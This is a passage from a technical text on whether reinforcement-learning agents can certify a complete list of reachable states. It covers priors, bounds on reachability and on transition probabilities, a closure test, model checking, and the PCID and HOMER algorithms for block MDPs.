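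Limiting episodes to H steps avoids the problem for near-optimal policies, but not for claim (a). With this limit, a fixed number of steps decides whether the agent achieves the goal "enter u within H steps". If η(u) is smaller than the permitted error, an agent that ignores u loses no more than that error. Claim (a) permits no error, so u cannot be ignored in this way.

The protection also applies only to each episode separately, so an arm that starts a million episodes with a wrong action will enter R about 100 times.

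### What a prior adds

A Bayesian could object that the argument treats every value of p as a live possibility, when some are far more plausible than others. With a prior over environments, n episodes without a discovery do yield a probability that the list is complete. Let w be the prior probability that no further state exists. Suppose that otherwise there is exactly one, which each episode enters with an unknown probability p. After n episodes without it,

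P(the list is complete, given the data) = w / (w + (1 − w)·m_n),

where m_n is the average of (1 − p)^n under the prior for p.

With w = 0.5 and n = 30,000, a uniform prior for p between 0 and 1 gives m_n = 1/(n + 1) and a 99.997% probability that the list is complete. If the prior instead spreads p evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10⁻¹² to 1, the same data give a probability of only 62%. A billion episodes would raise this to 81%.

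The uniform prior is so optimistic because it assumes that any extra state would probably turn up almost immediately. Half of its weight is on states that appear in at least half of all episodes, and it gives a probability of only 1 in 10,000 to states at least as rare as R.

The result also depends on w, the prior probability that nothing is missing, which someone has to choose beforehand. Statisticians often use a smooth prior for an unknown probability, such as a beta distribution. Such a prior assigns probability zero to p = 0, so using one alone sets w = 0, and the formula then gives zero however long exploration continues.

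Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the contrast-agent example. With a uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that the risk is below about 1.8%. Other priors that statisticians also call "noninformative" can bring this bound arbitrarily close to zero. With a prior based on the old agent's record, the bound is 0.11%.

They conclude that people should explicitly put what they know into the prior. This is good advice where such knowledge exists, as it did for the contrast agent. A company that had explored hundreds of similar robot arms might have a comparable record of how often a new state turned up late. But the data from a single arm do not contain that record.

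A Bayesian probability is also only an average over the environments in the prior. Even in the environment that contains R, a learner with the uniform prior would assign 99.997% probability to its list being complete if R did not appear in the first 30,000 episodes.

### Finding every state without knowing it

One can also drop the deadline and let the agent keep trying every action in every known state forever. Every transition with positive probability will then eventually occur, so the agent will find every reachable state with probability 1. Because there are finitely many states, its list will be complete after some finite time.

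But nothing in the data indicates that the latest discovery is the last one. Suppose the agent has found every state except R and then starts each of the next 10,000 episodes with a wrong action. It finds nothing new in those episodes, which always happens in the environment without R and happens 37% of the time in the environment with R. An agent that announces at some point that its list is complete is using a stopping rule, and the two-environment argument applies to stopping rules.

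Some methods for LTL goals offer a guarantee of this kind. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes how they replace the goal with an easier one that has adjustable parameters. The optimal policy for the easier goal becomes optimal for the original goal as the parameters approach a limit they can never reach. For some of these methods, a finite setting is enough. However, Alur and colleagues point out that the required setting depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and that in practice people use a large default value. The user cannot know whether that value is large enough.

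With a correct decoder, a single visit proves that a state exists, but episodes without a visit, however many, are only evidence that it does not. Each episode that had the highest possible probability p of reaching u but missed it multiplies the odds in favour of E over E′ by 1/(1 − p). If p is 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 such episodes multiply the odds by about 20. If p is 1 in a billion, they multiply the odds by only 1.00003.

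*Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries in a city. If 99% of the population report no burglary, burglary must at least be rare, but the same report from only 10% is much weaker evidence. With 99% surveyed, someone could find out whether there were any burglaries by asking the remaining 1%. Exploration has no equivalent final check, because however many episodes the agent has run, the next one could be the first to enter R.

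## Assumptions under which completeness can be certified

The two-environment argument depends on an extra state that can be arbitrarily rare. Prior knowledge that excludes such states makes a certificate possible. The useful kinds are a lower bound on how reachable every state is, a lower bound on transition probabilities, and the number of states.

### A lower bound on reachability

The minimum reachability assumption is that η_min exceeds a known number η₀, so for any state missing from the list, some policy reaches it with probability at least η₀. The learner doesn't know which policy that is. But if the state lies h steps from the start and there are A actions, an agent that acts uniformly at random makes the same h choices as the best policy with probability 1/A^h. It therefore reaches the state with probability at least η₀/A^h.

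In the arm example, with η₀ = 0.0001 and at most ten steps, this is about 1 in 10 billion. A learner that had a correct decoder and knew there were at most 22 states could run 64 billion random episodes and then certify its list with 95% confidence. Minimum reachability is therefore enough in principle, even with random exploration. Algorithms that search for good policies, such as the one by Misra and colleagues, avoid the factor A^h. The largest terms in Misra and colleagues' bound on the number of episodes grow as 1/η₀³, so a user who enters a value ten times lower to be safe may need a thousand times as much data.

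A stronger version of the assumption requires every policy to reach every state reasonably often. Van Vuren and colleagues adopt it and point out that most work on block MDPs requires only that each state be reached this often by some policy. They limit the ratio between the probabilities of any two next states after the same action, and between the probabilities of reaching the same state from two different states. If the limit is 2 and there are 20 latent states, every action leads from every state to every other with probability at least 1/40. Any policy, even one designed to avoid certain states, would then reach all 20 within 237 steps with at least 95% probability.

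But under the same limit, no action can lead to any particular state with probability above 1/10. An arm that reliably moves left on command violates the assumption. So does the arm in the running example, where an agent that always starts with the correct action never enters R.

An intermediate assumption concerns one known policy. Random play reaches every state of the arm at least about once in a million episodes. Someone who knew this, and knew that there were at most 22 states, could certify the list after 6.4 million random episodes. But this knowledge is about exactly the paths that the learner has yet to discover.

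Minimum reachability sets no lower bound on the probability of individual transitions. Suppose that, once in a billion tries, the last correct action takes the arm to the final failed state instead of L. That failed state is already one of the 22 states, and η_min is still 0.0001. A learner could correctly certify all 22 states without ever seeing this transition. The resulting model would then lack the transition, so a safety check of the model might not hold for the real arm.

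### A lower bound on transition probabilities

A known p_min, the lower bound on every nonzero transition probability, also implies a lower bound on reachability. If a state s is reachable in h transitions from a fixed start, some path leads there, and a policy can choose the action on that path at every step. Each transition along the path has probability at least p_min, so

η(s) ≥ p_min^h.

(If the start state varies at random, its probabilities need a lower bound too.)

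With p_min = 0.1 and five transitions, the formula guarantees only that η_min is at least 0.00001. This bound cannot be improved in general, because the only path to a state may have a 10% chance of success at each step and allow no second attempt. For the arm, p_min is 0.0001 and an episode has ten transitions, so the formula guarantees only 10⁻⁴⁰, although the true η_min is 0.0001. Setting η₀ to 10⁻⁴⁰ in an exploration algorithm would be completely impractical, so it is much better to use p_min one transition at a time.

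### The closure test

Assume for now that the learner sees latent states directly. It starts with a list containing only the start state, samples every action in each listed state n times, and adds any new state it reaches to the list. When every listed state–action pair has n samples and every successor is on the list, the list is closed, and the learner declares it complete.

Suppose this final list lacks a reachable state. Some path leads from the start to the missing state, and the first unlisted state on that path comes right after a listed one. The learner therefore tried the action that leads from the listed state to the unlisted one n times without reaching it, although each try had probability at least p_min of doing so. The chance of this is at most (1 − p_min)^n.

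Since the learner does not know where such a gap might be, it has to allow for all of them. The probabilities of a pair's successors add up to 1, so a pair has at most 1/p_min successors. With m pairs, the total chance of missing any transition is at most

m · (1/p_min) · (1 − p_min)^n,

and the learner needs an n that brings this down to δ. For m = 100, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there are up to 10,000 transitions, and the learner may miss each with probability at most 0.000005. This gives

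n ≥ ln(0.000005) / ln(0.99) ≈ 1,215

samples per pair, or 121,500 in total. Ashok and colleagues use the same formula to decide whether an agent has become trapped in a set of states.

The table shows how the requirement changes with p_min, for 100 pairs and 95% confidence. The last column gives the lower bound that p_min implies on the probability of reaching a state five transitions from the start.

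| p_min | Samples per pair | Total samples | Guaranteed η after five transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94 | 9,400 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 1,215 | 121,500 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.001 | about 14,500 | 1.45 million | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.0001 | about 168,000 | 16.8 million | 10⁻²⁰ |

The number of pairs affects the required sample size far less than p_min does. At p_min = 0.01, doubling the number of pairs adds only 69 samples per pair. The learner does not need to know the maximum number of pairs in advance. Ashok and colleagues count the pairs found so far and repeat their calculation in rounds, halving the error allowance each round so that the total never exceeds δ.

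The calculation covers every transition, so passing the test also means, with the same confidence, that the learner has seen every transition that can occur from a reachable state. A certificate based on minimum reachability does not include this.

The test requires repeatable access to every listed state. The arm has 80 state–action pairs, since no actions are taken in the two states that end an episode, and with p_min = 0.0001 each pair needs about 166,000 samples. The total is about 13 million samples, which is feasible on a simulator that can save and restore any state. A physical arm has to start from the beginning each time. To try each of the four actions in R 166,000 times, it would have to reach R again for every sample, which takes 10,000 episodes on average. That is about 6.6 billion episodes, and the learner cannot skip R's actions, because one of them might lead to another undiscovered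 state.

The other requirement is an error-free decoder. If the decoder assigns R's images to the failed state, R never appears as a new successor, and the list closes without it. In a block MDP, the learner must train its decoder on the images collected so far, which may include none from R. The closure test therefore handles rare transitions only if the learner already has some other way to recognize a new state.

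### How model checkers use p_min

Statistical model checking simulates a system many times to estimate how likely it is to satisfy a property. This needs no prior knowledge of the system if the property concerns a fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, it is hard to decide when to stop a simulation that has not yet reached its goal.

Daca and colleagues solved this for Markov chains, which have no actions to choose. In their example with the states t and u, the simulation can stop once the run is almost certainly trapped between the two. If there were a way out, it would have probability at least p_min from t or from u, so the probability of missing it after leaving each state k times is at most (1 − p_min)^k. With p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each state give 99% confidence. An earlier method set the number of runs in advance from p_min and the number of states |S|. It needed on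 the order of (1/p_min)^|S| runs, or 10²⁰ for a chain with ten states and the same p_min.

A run can appear to be trapped in several different sets of states before it really is, and each is another chance for error. Daca and colleagues therefore require more visits each time a new candidate set appears. Their test shows that a run will not leave the region it has entered, but it does not establish a complete list of reachable states, because other parts of the chain may remain unexplored.

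Ashok and colleagues extended this approach to systems in which one agent or two opposing players choose actions. Their learner is given p_min and the actions available in each state it visits, but not the number of states, and it always starts from the initial state. It calculates an interval for the best achievable probability of reaching a goal. Any probability that the data do not account for widens this interval, because it could lead to either success or failure.

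They also tested a learner that knows exactly how many successors each state–action pair has. It needs no statistics to decide when to stop looking for new successors, because it can stop once it has seen that many. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, this learner produced an interval narrower than 0.1 on all 16 benchmark problems. The learner that knows only p_min did so on 6, and on 5 others its interval still ran from 0 to 1.

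On the wlan-0 problem, both learners visited all 2,954 states. With successor counts, the interval's width shrank to almost zero. With p_min alone, it was still 0.87, because the learner had no guarantee that it had found every state and had to allow for successors that did not exist. However, finding every state is not always necessary for a narrow interval. On rabin-3, the learner with p_min explored only 4% of 27,766 states and still obtained an interval 0.026 wide.

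### A certificate for reaching a target

Akshay and colleagues use p_min to construct a certificate that rare transitions would otherwise make impossible. The certificate is a set of state ranks showing that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. To compute the ranks, the learner estimates all transition probabilities and finds each state's expected number of steps to the target in the estimated model. In that model, the rank falls by exactly 1 per step on average.

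The average fall may be smaller in the real environment because the estimates are slightly wrong. Let e be the total error in the estimated probabilities and B the highest rank. The errors can change the average fall by at most B·e, so the certificate remains valid if B·e is below 1. A known p_min puts an upper limit on B, so the learner can work out how accurate its estimates must be.

Their Theorem 8 guarantees a correct certificate with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the policy does reach the target with probability 1 from every state. The number of samples is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, log(1/δ) and

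D / (p_min/2)^D,

where D is the greatest distance to the target, in steps, from any state. This grows exponentially with D. For p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, the proof asks for a total error below about 3 in 100 million. Since statistical errors typically shrink with the square root of the sample size, that suggests something like 10¹⁵ samples. The learner does not know D either, and can only use the fact that it is smaller than the number of states. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the exponential growth is necessary.

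Their experiments suggest that the condition B·e < 1 is much stricter than necessary. In seven small environments, they calculated the ranks in one model, changed the transition probabilities slightly, and checked whether the ranks still worked. The condition held in only four environments, but the certificate remained valid in all seven. In the most extreme case, which had 100 states, a single rare transition raised B to about 10,667. With e = 0.01, the theory could not rule out an average rise of more than 100 per step, but the smallest average fall was 0.958.

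This is encouraging about the condition, but it gives little indication of how much data a learner would need, because Akshay and colleagues set the errors themselves and did no sampling. The theorem also takes the list of states as given. If the policy could enter an unlisted state, that state would have no rank, and the proof would no longer apply. Someone exploring an unknown environment would first have to show that the list is complete, for example with the closure test.

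### The number of states

If the learner knows exactly how many reachable states there are, it can stop when it has found that many. This certificate has no probability of error and does not require the learner to sample anything repeatedly. In the arm example, a learner that has found 21 of the 22 states knows that one is missing. If it keeps starting with a wrong action, it will find R after 10,000 episodes on average. It can then stop, whereas the closure test would need billions of episodes to examine R's own actions. However, knowing the number of states does not help the learner detect missing transitions.

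An upper bound on the number of states is much less useful. A learner that has found 21 states and knows there are at most 25 could have a complete list or be missing up to four states. Both environments in the two-environment argument satisfy the bound, so the argument still applies. The bound certifies completeness only if the learner finds all 25. A lower bound can show that a list is incomplete but never that it is complete.

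An upper bound on the number of states is still useful when combined with other knowledge, because it limits how many unlisted states there could be. The calculations with random exploration above required such a limit. Misra and colleagues likewise need a number N that is at least the number of states, in addition to their bound on η_min. Setting N high to be safe again greatly increases the bound on the number of episodes, because its largest term grows as N⁸, so doubling N multiplies that term by 256.

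Counting also requires agreement on what counts as one state. For example, the arm has only 21 states if R and the failed state with the same dynamics count as one. A decoder that splits one state into two is more dangerous, because the learner could reach 22 entries, one of them a duplicate, and stop without having found R. The clustering method that van Vuren and colleagues use takes the number of latent states as an input and sorts the observations into that many groups. If the number is too low, the method must put different states into the same group.

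The same dependence on a state count appeared decades earlier in the theory of automata testing. An automaton here is a machine with finitely many internal states and no randomness, which produces an output for each input. The tester sees the outputs but not the states. In 1956 Edward Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results, although a different experiment could tell the two apart. Knowing an upper bound on the number of states removes this obstacle for a broad class of machines.

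Tsun Chow's W-method (1978) turned this into a procedure for testing software. The tester has a design with n states and wants to know whether a program behaves the same way, assuming that the program has at most m states. The tester resets the program before each test, and the tests together cover every transition of the design. After each transition, the tester tries every sequence of up to m − n further inputs, followed in separate tests by each input sequence in a set W, whose outputs together distinguish any two states of the design. If the program does have at most m states and passes every test, it matches the design completely.

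Each extra state the tester allows for multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of inputs. With four inputs, allowing for five extra states requires about 1,000 times as many tests. A program with more than m states could still pass every test and misbehave only after a longer sequence, just as the arm reaches L only after ten correct actions.

The tester of an automaton needs a limit on the number of states even when the machine has no randomness, because the tester has no decoder and two different states may produce the same outputs for a long time. The limit bounds how long a difference between them can stay hidden. If the tester could recognize a new state on seeing it, as the closure test requires of the learner, that test would need only one sample per pair, since p_min is in effect 1.

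### Where the bounds could come from

Completeness is easiest to certify in software. In a deterministic simulator with fully visible states, one sample per state-action pair is enough, and the closure test has no chance of error. This holds only if the visible state includes everything that affects the next step, such as internal timers. In a game that rolls two dice per move and uses only their sum, the rarest outcome has probability 1/36, and about 400 samples per pair are enough for 100 pairs.

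A model written in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, includes explicit transition probabilities. Daca and colleagues point out that a user can therefore find p_min from the program text without constructing the full set of states. They also mention chemical reaction systems, where bounds on the reaction rates are typically known.

But a correct bound can be too small to be useful in practice. If a simulator draws one 32-bit random number per step and is otherwise deterministic, every transition probability is a multiple of 2⁻³², so 2⁻³² is a valid p_min. With 100 pairs, the closure test would then need about 128 billion samples of each pair.

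Physical noise makes it even harder to choose a valid p_min. Suppose an arm aims at the centre of a cell 10 mm wide, and its error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mm. It lands in the next cell to the right about once in 3.5 million attempts, and in the one after that with probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹. A valid p_min would have to be no larger than that. Engineering limits help most when they make a transition impossible. For example, if a mechanical stop prevents errors above 4 mm, p_min no longer has to allow for either of these transitions.

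Reliability data usually give an upper bound on the probability of a failure, whereas p_min must be a lower bound on the probability of any failure that can occur. For example, a manufacturer may promise that a brake fails at most once in a million uses. A brake that fails less often makes the certificate harder to obtain, unless the engineers can show that the failure cannot happen at all.

State counts have a similar problem. A machine with ten on–off switches has at most 1,024 switch settings, but safety interlocks may prevent some of them. The exact number of reachable settings then depends on how the interlocks work, which may be something the exploration was meant to discover.

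### When a bound is wrong

Setting p_min or η₀ too low makes exploration take longer, but the guarantee still holds. Setting either too high can produce a false certificate. With an exact count, the risky error is instead a number that is too low, because it ends the search early. A number that is too high prevents the search from ending.

Suppose a user of the arm simulator believes p_min is 0.01 when it is really 0.0001. The closure test then samples each pair 1,215 times, which gives 3,645 samples of the three wrong first actions. There is a 69% chance (0.9999^3645) that R appears in none of them, and the user would then receive a certificate of completeness at 95% confidence for a list without R.

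The stated confidence holds only if the assumption does. An engineer who is 90% sure that a value of p_min is correct has to add the remaining 10% to δ. If δ is 5%, the chance of a false certificate could be as high as 15%. More data would reduce δ but would not help with the 10% unless they showed that the value was wrong.

Data can sometimes reveal that an assumption is wrong. Finding a 23rd state, for example, would refute a count of 22. In the 31% of explorations in which R does appear, it usually appears only once. If its probability were at least 0.01, the user would expect about 12 appearances in 1,215 samples of the same action, and the chance of seeing at most one would be about 1 in 15,000. A single sighting is therefore strong evidence that the assumed p_min is wrong. But explorations that end in a false certificate never find R, so they give no such warning.

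## How layer-by-layer algorithms find states and tell them apart

The closure test requires a learner that recognizes a new state when it sees one. In a block MDP, the learner starts without a decoder, and training one requires images from states that the learner may not be able to reach without it. Two algorithms from 2019, PCID and HOMER, solve this problem by exploring one layer at a time. In each layer, they learn to tell the states apart, then train policies for returning to them. For both algorithms, these policies provably reach every latent state if the user knows a lower bound on η_min.

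### From one layer to the next

Suppose the agent has a policy cover for layer h − 1. To explore layer h, it picks a policy from the cover at random, follows it to layer h − 1, and then takes a random action. Du and colleagues prove that this reaches every state in layer h reasonably often. Let M be the largest number of states in any layer and A the number of actions. Suppose the cover has at most M policies and, for each state s, includes one that reaches s with probability at least η(s)/2.

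- A randomly chosen policy reaches s with probability at least η(s)/(2M), so the agent takes any given action in s with probability at least η(s)/(2MA).
- The best policy for reaching a state s′ in layer h takes that action in s with probability at most η(s), because no policy reaches s more often than that.
- Random exploration therefore tries every state–action pair at least 1/(2MA) times as often as the best policy does. Where the agent goes next depends only on the pair, so

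P(s′) ≥ η(s′) / (2MA).

The factor 1/(2MA) is the same in layer 100 as in layer 2 because the agent trains new policies for each layer before starting the next.

For the arm, M is 3 and A is 4, so exploration of the last layer reaches L with probability at least 1/24. With a perfect cover the probability is 1/8, because there are two listed states before the last action and four actions to try in each. Instead of searching through a million sequences, the agent runs ten searches over four actions each, one at the start and one at each of the nine prefix states. These searches take 40 of the agent's 76 episodes, and it spends the other 36 trying actions in the failed states.

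R gains nothing from this, since the bound is proportional to η(s′). The agent must simply collect enough episodes in each layer for the rarest state to turn up. By the bound, about

n = (2MA/η_min) · ln(MH/δ)

episodes per layer are enough to see every state at least once with probability 1 − δ.

η_min also determines how accurate the trained policies must be. Mhammedi and colleagues explain that small errors in each layer could otherwise compound exponentially over an episode. If the learner collects enough data to bring each policy's error below η_min/2, the policy for state s reaches s with probability at least η(s) − η_min/2, which is at least η(s)/2. The next layer therefore starts from the same guarantee as the previous one.

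If the learner misses a state, it trains no policy for it, and the agent reaches the state's successors only by chance. When the learner misses a state because it is rare, the states reachable only through it are at least as rare. Merging two states can hide much more. Suppose the decoder gives the fifth prefix state and the failed state in the same layer a single entry. Every policy ends up in one of the two and so always reaches that entry, which leaves the learner no basis for choosing the policy that plays the first five actions correctly. If it keeps a policy that leads to the failed state, exploration of the later layers finds only failed states. The list then lacks five prefix states and L, although an agent that played the correct actions could reach each of them in every episode.

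### PCID: grouping states by what came before

Du and colleagues' PCID (Policy Cover via Inductive Decoding) algorithm takes three steps to tell the states in a layer apart by the state–action pairs that lead to them.

1. **Regression.** The agent explores the layer as above and records the decoded previous state, the action and the new image. It then trains a function to predict the previous state and action from the image. With least-squares training and unlimited data, the best prediction is a vector of probabilities, one for each state–action pair that might have come before. All images of a latent state get the same vector.
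2. **Clustering.** The agent collects fresh images and computes their vectors. The learner picks any vector, groups it with all others within a distance τ, and repeats this with the remaining vectors until none are left. Each group becomes an entry on the list, and the decoder assigns every image to the nearest group.
3. **Dynamic programming.** The learner estimates the transition probabilities by counting. Working backwards through the estimated model, it then computes a policy for reaching each new entry.

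After the arm's first action, the vector has four components, one per action. For the prefix state it is (1, 0, 0, 0) if the first action is the correct one, and for the failed state it is (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The distance between these vectors, the sum of their absolute differences, is 2, the largest possible. But R has the same vector as the failed state, because the same three actions lead to both in the same proportions. PCID would therefore group images of R with those of the failed state, no matter how many images it had.

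Du and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. Their separability condition requires the vectors of any two states in a layer to be at least γ > 0 apart when all previous state–action pairs are equally common. They also prove that if two vectors are equal under this uniform weighting, they are equal under every other weighting, so changing the exploration policy would not separate them.

Theorem 4.1 states that PCID returns an additive ε-cover with probability at least 1 − δ if the environment is separable and the class of candidate functions is rich enough. The permitted ε is at most of order η_min³γ/(M⁴A³H). Leaving out constants and logarithms of M, A, H and 1/δ, each layer needs the following numbers of episodes, where |G| is the number of candidate functions. (The paper writes K for A and μ_min for η_min.)

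- Regression: M⁴A⁴H · log|G| / (ε · η_min³ · γ²)
- Clustering: MA/η_min
- Transition probabilities: M²AH² / (η_min · ε²)

With the largest permitted ε, the last number grows as 1/η_min⁷, so an η_min ten times smaller would require ten million times as many episodes.

Clustering needs the fewest episodes, but the completeness of the list depends on it, because a state with no image in this sample gets no entry. To make R separable, suppose that only one of the three wrong first actions can lead to it, still with probability 1 in 10,000. With M = 3, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula for n gives about 1.5 million episodes per layer. A user who believed η_min was 0.01 would collect only about 15,400, and 68% of the time none of them would reach R.

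The proof gives more than a cover. It shows that the entries on the list correspond one to one with the true latent states and that the decoder is right for nearly all images of each state. Under these conditions, PCID therefore establishes claim (a), complete discovery, without a decoder given in advance. The user must know γ as well as η_min, since the clustering threshold τ depends on it. (The theorem gives τ as γ/(30MA), but the proof uses a value smaller by a factor of η_min.)

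Rare states can also make common ones hard to distinguish. Du and colleagues give an example with two states, s₁ and s₂, and a single action. The agent moves from s₁ to either of two next states with probability 0.5 each, and from s₂ to the same two states with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. If s₁ and s₂ are equally common, the vectors of the two next states are about 0.95 apart. If the agent is in s₂ only once in 1,000 episodes, the distance falls to about 0.003, although each next state still appears in about half of all episodes. The learner would then need to estimate the vectors very accurately to avoid merging the two next states.

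When all transitions are deterministic, both conditions hold automatically. Each state has a sequence of actions that reaches it with certainty, so η_min is 1. No state–action pair can lead to two different states, so γ is 2. A simpler version of PCID then finds such a sequence for every latent state using on the order of M²A²H·log|G| episodes. The user needs an upper limit on the number of states per layer and a suitable class of functions, but no bound on rare events.

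### HOMER: telling real transitions from imposters

Misra and colleagues designed HOMER to work without separability. The agent explores the layer as before and collects pairs of transitions, each made up of an image x, an action a and the next image x′. For each pair, the learner tosses a coin to decide whether to keep the first transition or make an imposter by replacing its x′ with the one from the second. It then trains a classifier to tell real transitions from imposters.

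The classifier sees only a compressed version of the images. One function gives x one of N labels, a second function does the same for x′, and the classifier uses these labels and the action. To classify well, it must keep apart any images that call for different answers. The best possible estimate of the probability that a transition is real is

T(s′ | s, a) / (T(s′ | s, a) + ρ(s′)),

where ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the exploration data.

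After the arm's first action, the prefix state makes up 1/4 of the data. When an image of the prefix state follows the correct action, the estimate is therefore 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and when it follows a wrong action, the estimate is 0. For the failed state, the estimate is about 0.57 after a wrong action and 0 after the correct one, so the classifier must give the prefix and failed states different labels. For R after a wrong action, the estimate is 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.000075), which is also about 0.57, so R and the failed state can share a label without making the classifier any worse.

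Two images can share a label in this way if they are backward kinematically inseparable, meaning that the previous image and action have the same probabilities given either one, whatever distribution they are drawn from. Two images are forward inseparable if every action leads from both to the same next images with the same probabilities, and kinematically inseparable if both conditions hold. Only the backward condition matters for exploration, because one policy is then best for reaching all images with the same label.

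The learner then trains a policy for each label, with a reward of 1 for reaching an image with that label. It uses Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which starts with the last action and works back to the first. To learn which action to take at step t, it uses the cover for that layer to get there, takes a random action, and follows the policies already trained for the later steps. It then selects the rule from images to actions that earned the most reward.

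The finished policy therefore doesn't have to begin like any policy in the earlier covers. In the example with X, Y, Z and G, PSDP chooses a1 as the first action, although none of the best policies for X, Y and Z starts with it.

HOMER's guarantee of a 1/2-cover (Theorem 2) depends on two inputs that the algorithm does not estimate. N must be at least the true number of kinematically inseparable classes, and η must be at most η_min. The theorem also requires function classes that contain the best classifier and good enough policies. If N is too small, the classifier may have to give the same label to images from different classes, and if η is too large, the algorithm collects too little data.

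Unlike the proof for PCID, this theorem does not guarantee a correct list of states. HOMER may split the images of one state across several labels, and it may give the same label to states that differ only in what happens next. Combining the labels from the two functions can separate states that share a label, and doing so recovered nearly all of the true dynamics in the experiments, but Theorem 2 does not cover this step.

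### The combination-lock experiments

Both groups tested their algorithms on simulated combination locks, in which the agent must choose correctly at every step to reach a reward at the end. Du and colleagues' lock has two good states and one dead state at each step, and four actions. In a good state, two actions lead to the next good states and the other two lead to the dead state, which the agent can't leave. In the random version, an action that would normally lead to one good state leads to the other 10% of the time. With H steps, 1/2^H of all action sequences avoid the dead state, or about one in a million for 20 steps.

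Du and colleagues compared PCID, which received noisy observations, with two methods that saw the latent states directly. One was ordinary Q-learning, which mostly repeats the actions that have worked best and sometimes tries a random one, and the other was Q-learning with near-optimal exploration. They gave each method 100,000 episodes per lock and repeated every run 25 times. Ordinary Q-learning failed on locks with 15 or more steps. When the observations identified the state perfectly, PCID needed about five times as many episodes as Q-learning with near-optimal exploration, and the number it needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the lock. PCID failed on a random 40-step lock when the noise was enough to violate the block assumption severely.

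Misra and colleagues made the lock harder. It has ten actions, and each good state has only one correct action, which leads to either of the next two good states at random. No fixed sequence of actions works reliably, so the agent must recognize which good state it is in. The agent also gets a small reward for entering the dead state, which draws it away from the goal. Their comparison included A2C and PPO, two standard learning algorithms, with and without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar observations. Each algorithm had up to 10 million episodes to learn a policy with at least half the optimal value.

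| Algorithm | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|
| A2C and PPO | 3 steps |
| A2C and PPO with the novelty bonus | 25 steps |
| PCID | none |
| HOMER | 100 steps, the longest tested |

PCID failed because this lock is not separable. The two good states at each step come from the same state–action pairs with equal probability, so their vectors are identical and PCID merges them. PCID's policies choose actions by decoded state, so the agent had to take the same action in both. HOMER can also merge the two states in its backward labels, but its policies choose actions from the images and can still take a different action in each state.

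The lock later became a standard benchmark for block MDPs, according to *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022) used the same design with 6 to 100 steps to compare HOMER with a newer algorithm, BRIEE. Mhammedi and colleagues then found that their algorithm, MusIK, performed at least as well as HOMER and BRIEE. MusIK's guarantee also does not need a bound on η_min.

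These locks test whether an algorithm can find states like L, but they contain no states like R. η_min is 1/2 in the lock that only HOMER solved and 0.9 in the random version of the earlier lock. Solving a 100-step lock shows that an algorithm can find a long sequence of correct actions, but not that it can find states that even the best policy rarely reaches.

### States that the agent visits but does not recognize

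Exploration can reach a state many times without adding it to the list if the training objective does not require the decoder to distinguish that state from another. Lamb and colleagues give an example with a one-step inverse model, which predicts the action taken between two consecutive images. Six states form a ring, and the agent can move one place forward or back. Suppose the decoder merges each state with the one opposite (s₁ with s₄, s₂ with s₅, and s₃ with s₆). The three merged entries also form a ring, and a move forward still looks different from a move back. The model therefore predicts every action correctly, even though the list has only three entries for six states.

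Such a merger can also reduce coverage. Misra and colleagues describe an environment in which a one-step inverse model merges two states because the same last action leads to both. A policy that always reaches the first state earns the full reward for reaching the merged state, so the learner may keep that policy and have none that reaches the second.

Decoders trained to reconstruct images can miss states for another reason. Misra and colleagues consider observations made of many bits, where the first bit gives the state and the others are random noise. A decoder that can store only one bit does no better by storing the state bit than by storing a noise bit, and it does worse if one state is more common than the other, because a guess at the state bit is then right more than half of the time. If one state appears in only 1 image in 10,000, ignoring the state bit causes an error in 1 image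 in 10,000, while ignoring a noise bit causes an error in half of them. The reconstruction objective therefore favours dropping the states that are hardest to find.

Practical shortcuts can have the same effect. In their experiments, Du and colleagues replaced the clustering step with standard k-means and reduced the number of groups whenever one had fewer than 30 images. With at most 1,000 episodes per layer, a state that appeared in less than 3% of them could not keep its own group. This did no harm in the locks, where no state is that rare, but in the arm it would remove R even if R were separable.

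Data on dynamics alone cannot separate some states, such as R and the failed state after a wrong first action. Such states count as one in what Misra and colleagues call the canonical form of a block MDP. Even if R matters for another reason, a million visits would not give PCID or HOMER a basis for listing it separately. The learner needs another signal, such as a contact sensor with its own label.

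Neither algorithm's decoder can indicate that a state was absent from the training data. PCID always returns the nearest group, and HOMER always returns one of N labels. After training, a count of newly discovered states would therefore stay at zero even if the agent entered new ones.

PCID computes a quantity that could help detect new states. When its guarantee holds, nearly all images of a listed state have vectors close to the centre of their group, so a vector far from every centre suggests a new state. But a vector close to a centre is weak evidence that the state is already listed, because the learner never trained its function on images of a new state, and the function could map them close to an existing centre.

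### Looking more than one step ahead

To prevent mergers like those in the ring, Lamb and colleagues proposed AC-State, a multi-step inverse model that takes two images k steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took between them. They apply it to environments where the agent controls one part, which changes deterministically, and the other part, such as a television in the background, changes independently of the agent's actions. Among the decoders with the lowest prediction error, the method selects the one with the fewest states. According to the original theory, it was enough to let k run up to the diameter D, the largest number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other.

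In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found two errors in this. The model can learn that states a and b are different only if there is a starting state from which the agent can reach both in exactly the same number of steps. The first action then shows which of the two the agent was heading for. They call the smallest such number the witness distance of a and b, and it can be larger than D.

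Their example has four states, a, b, c and d, and a diameter of 3. The agent's choice of action makes a difference only in a. From there it can be in b or d after one step, in a or c after two, and in a, b or d after three. Since c and d are never both possible after the same number of steps up to three, a model limited to three steps need not separate them. After four steps the agent can be in either one. Levine and colleagues prove that 2D² + D steps are enough whenever the witness distance is finite, which gives 210 steps for a diameter of 10. They also construct environments in which about D²/2 steps are too few.

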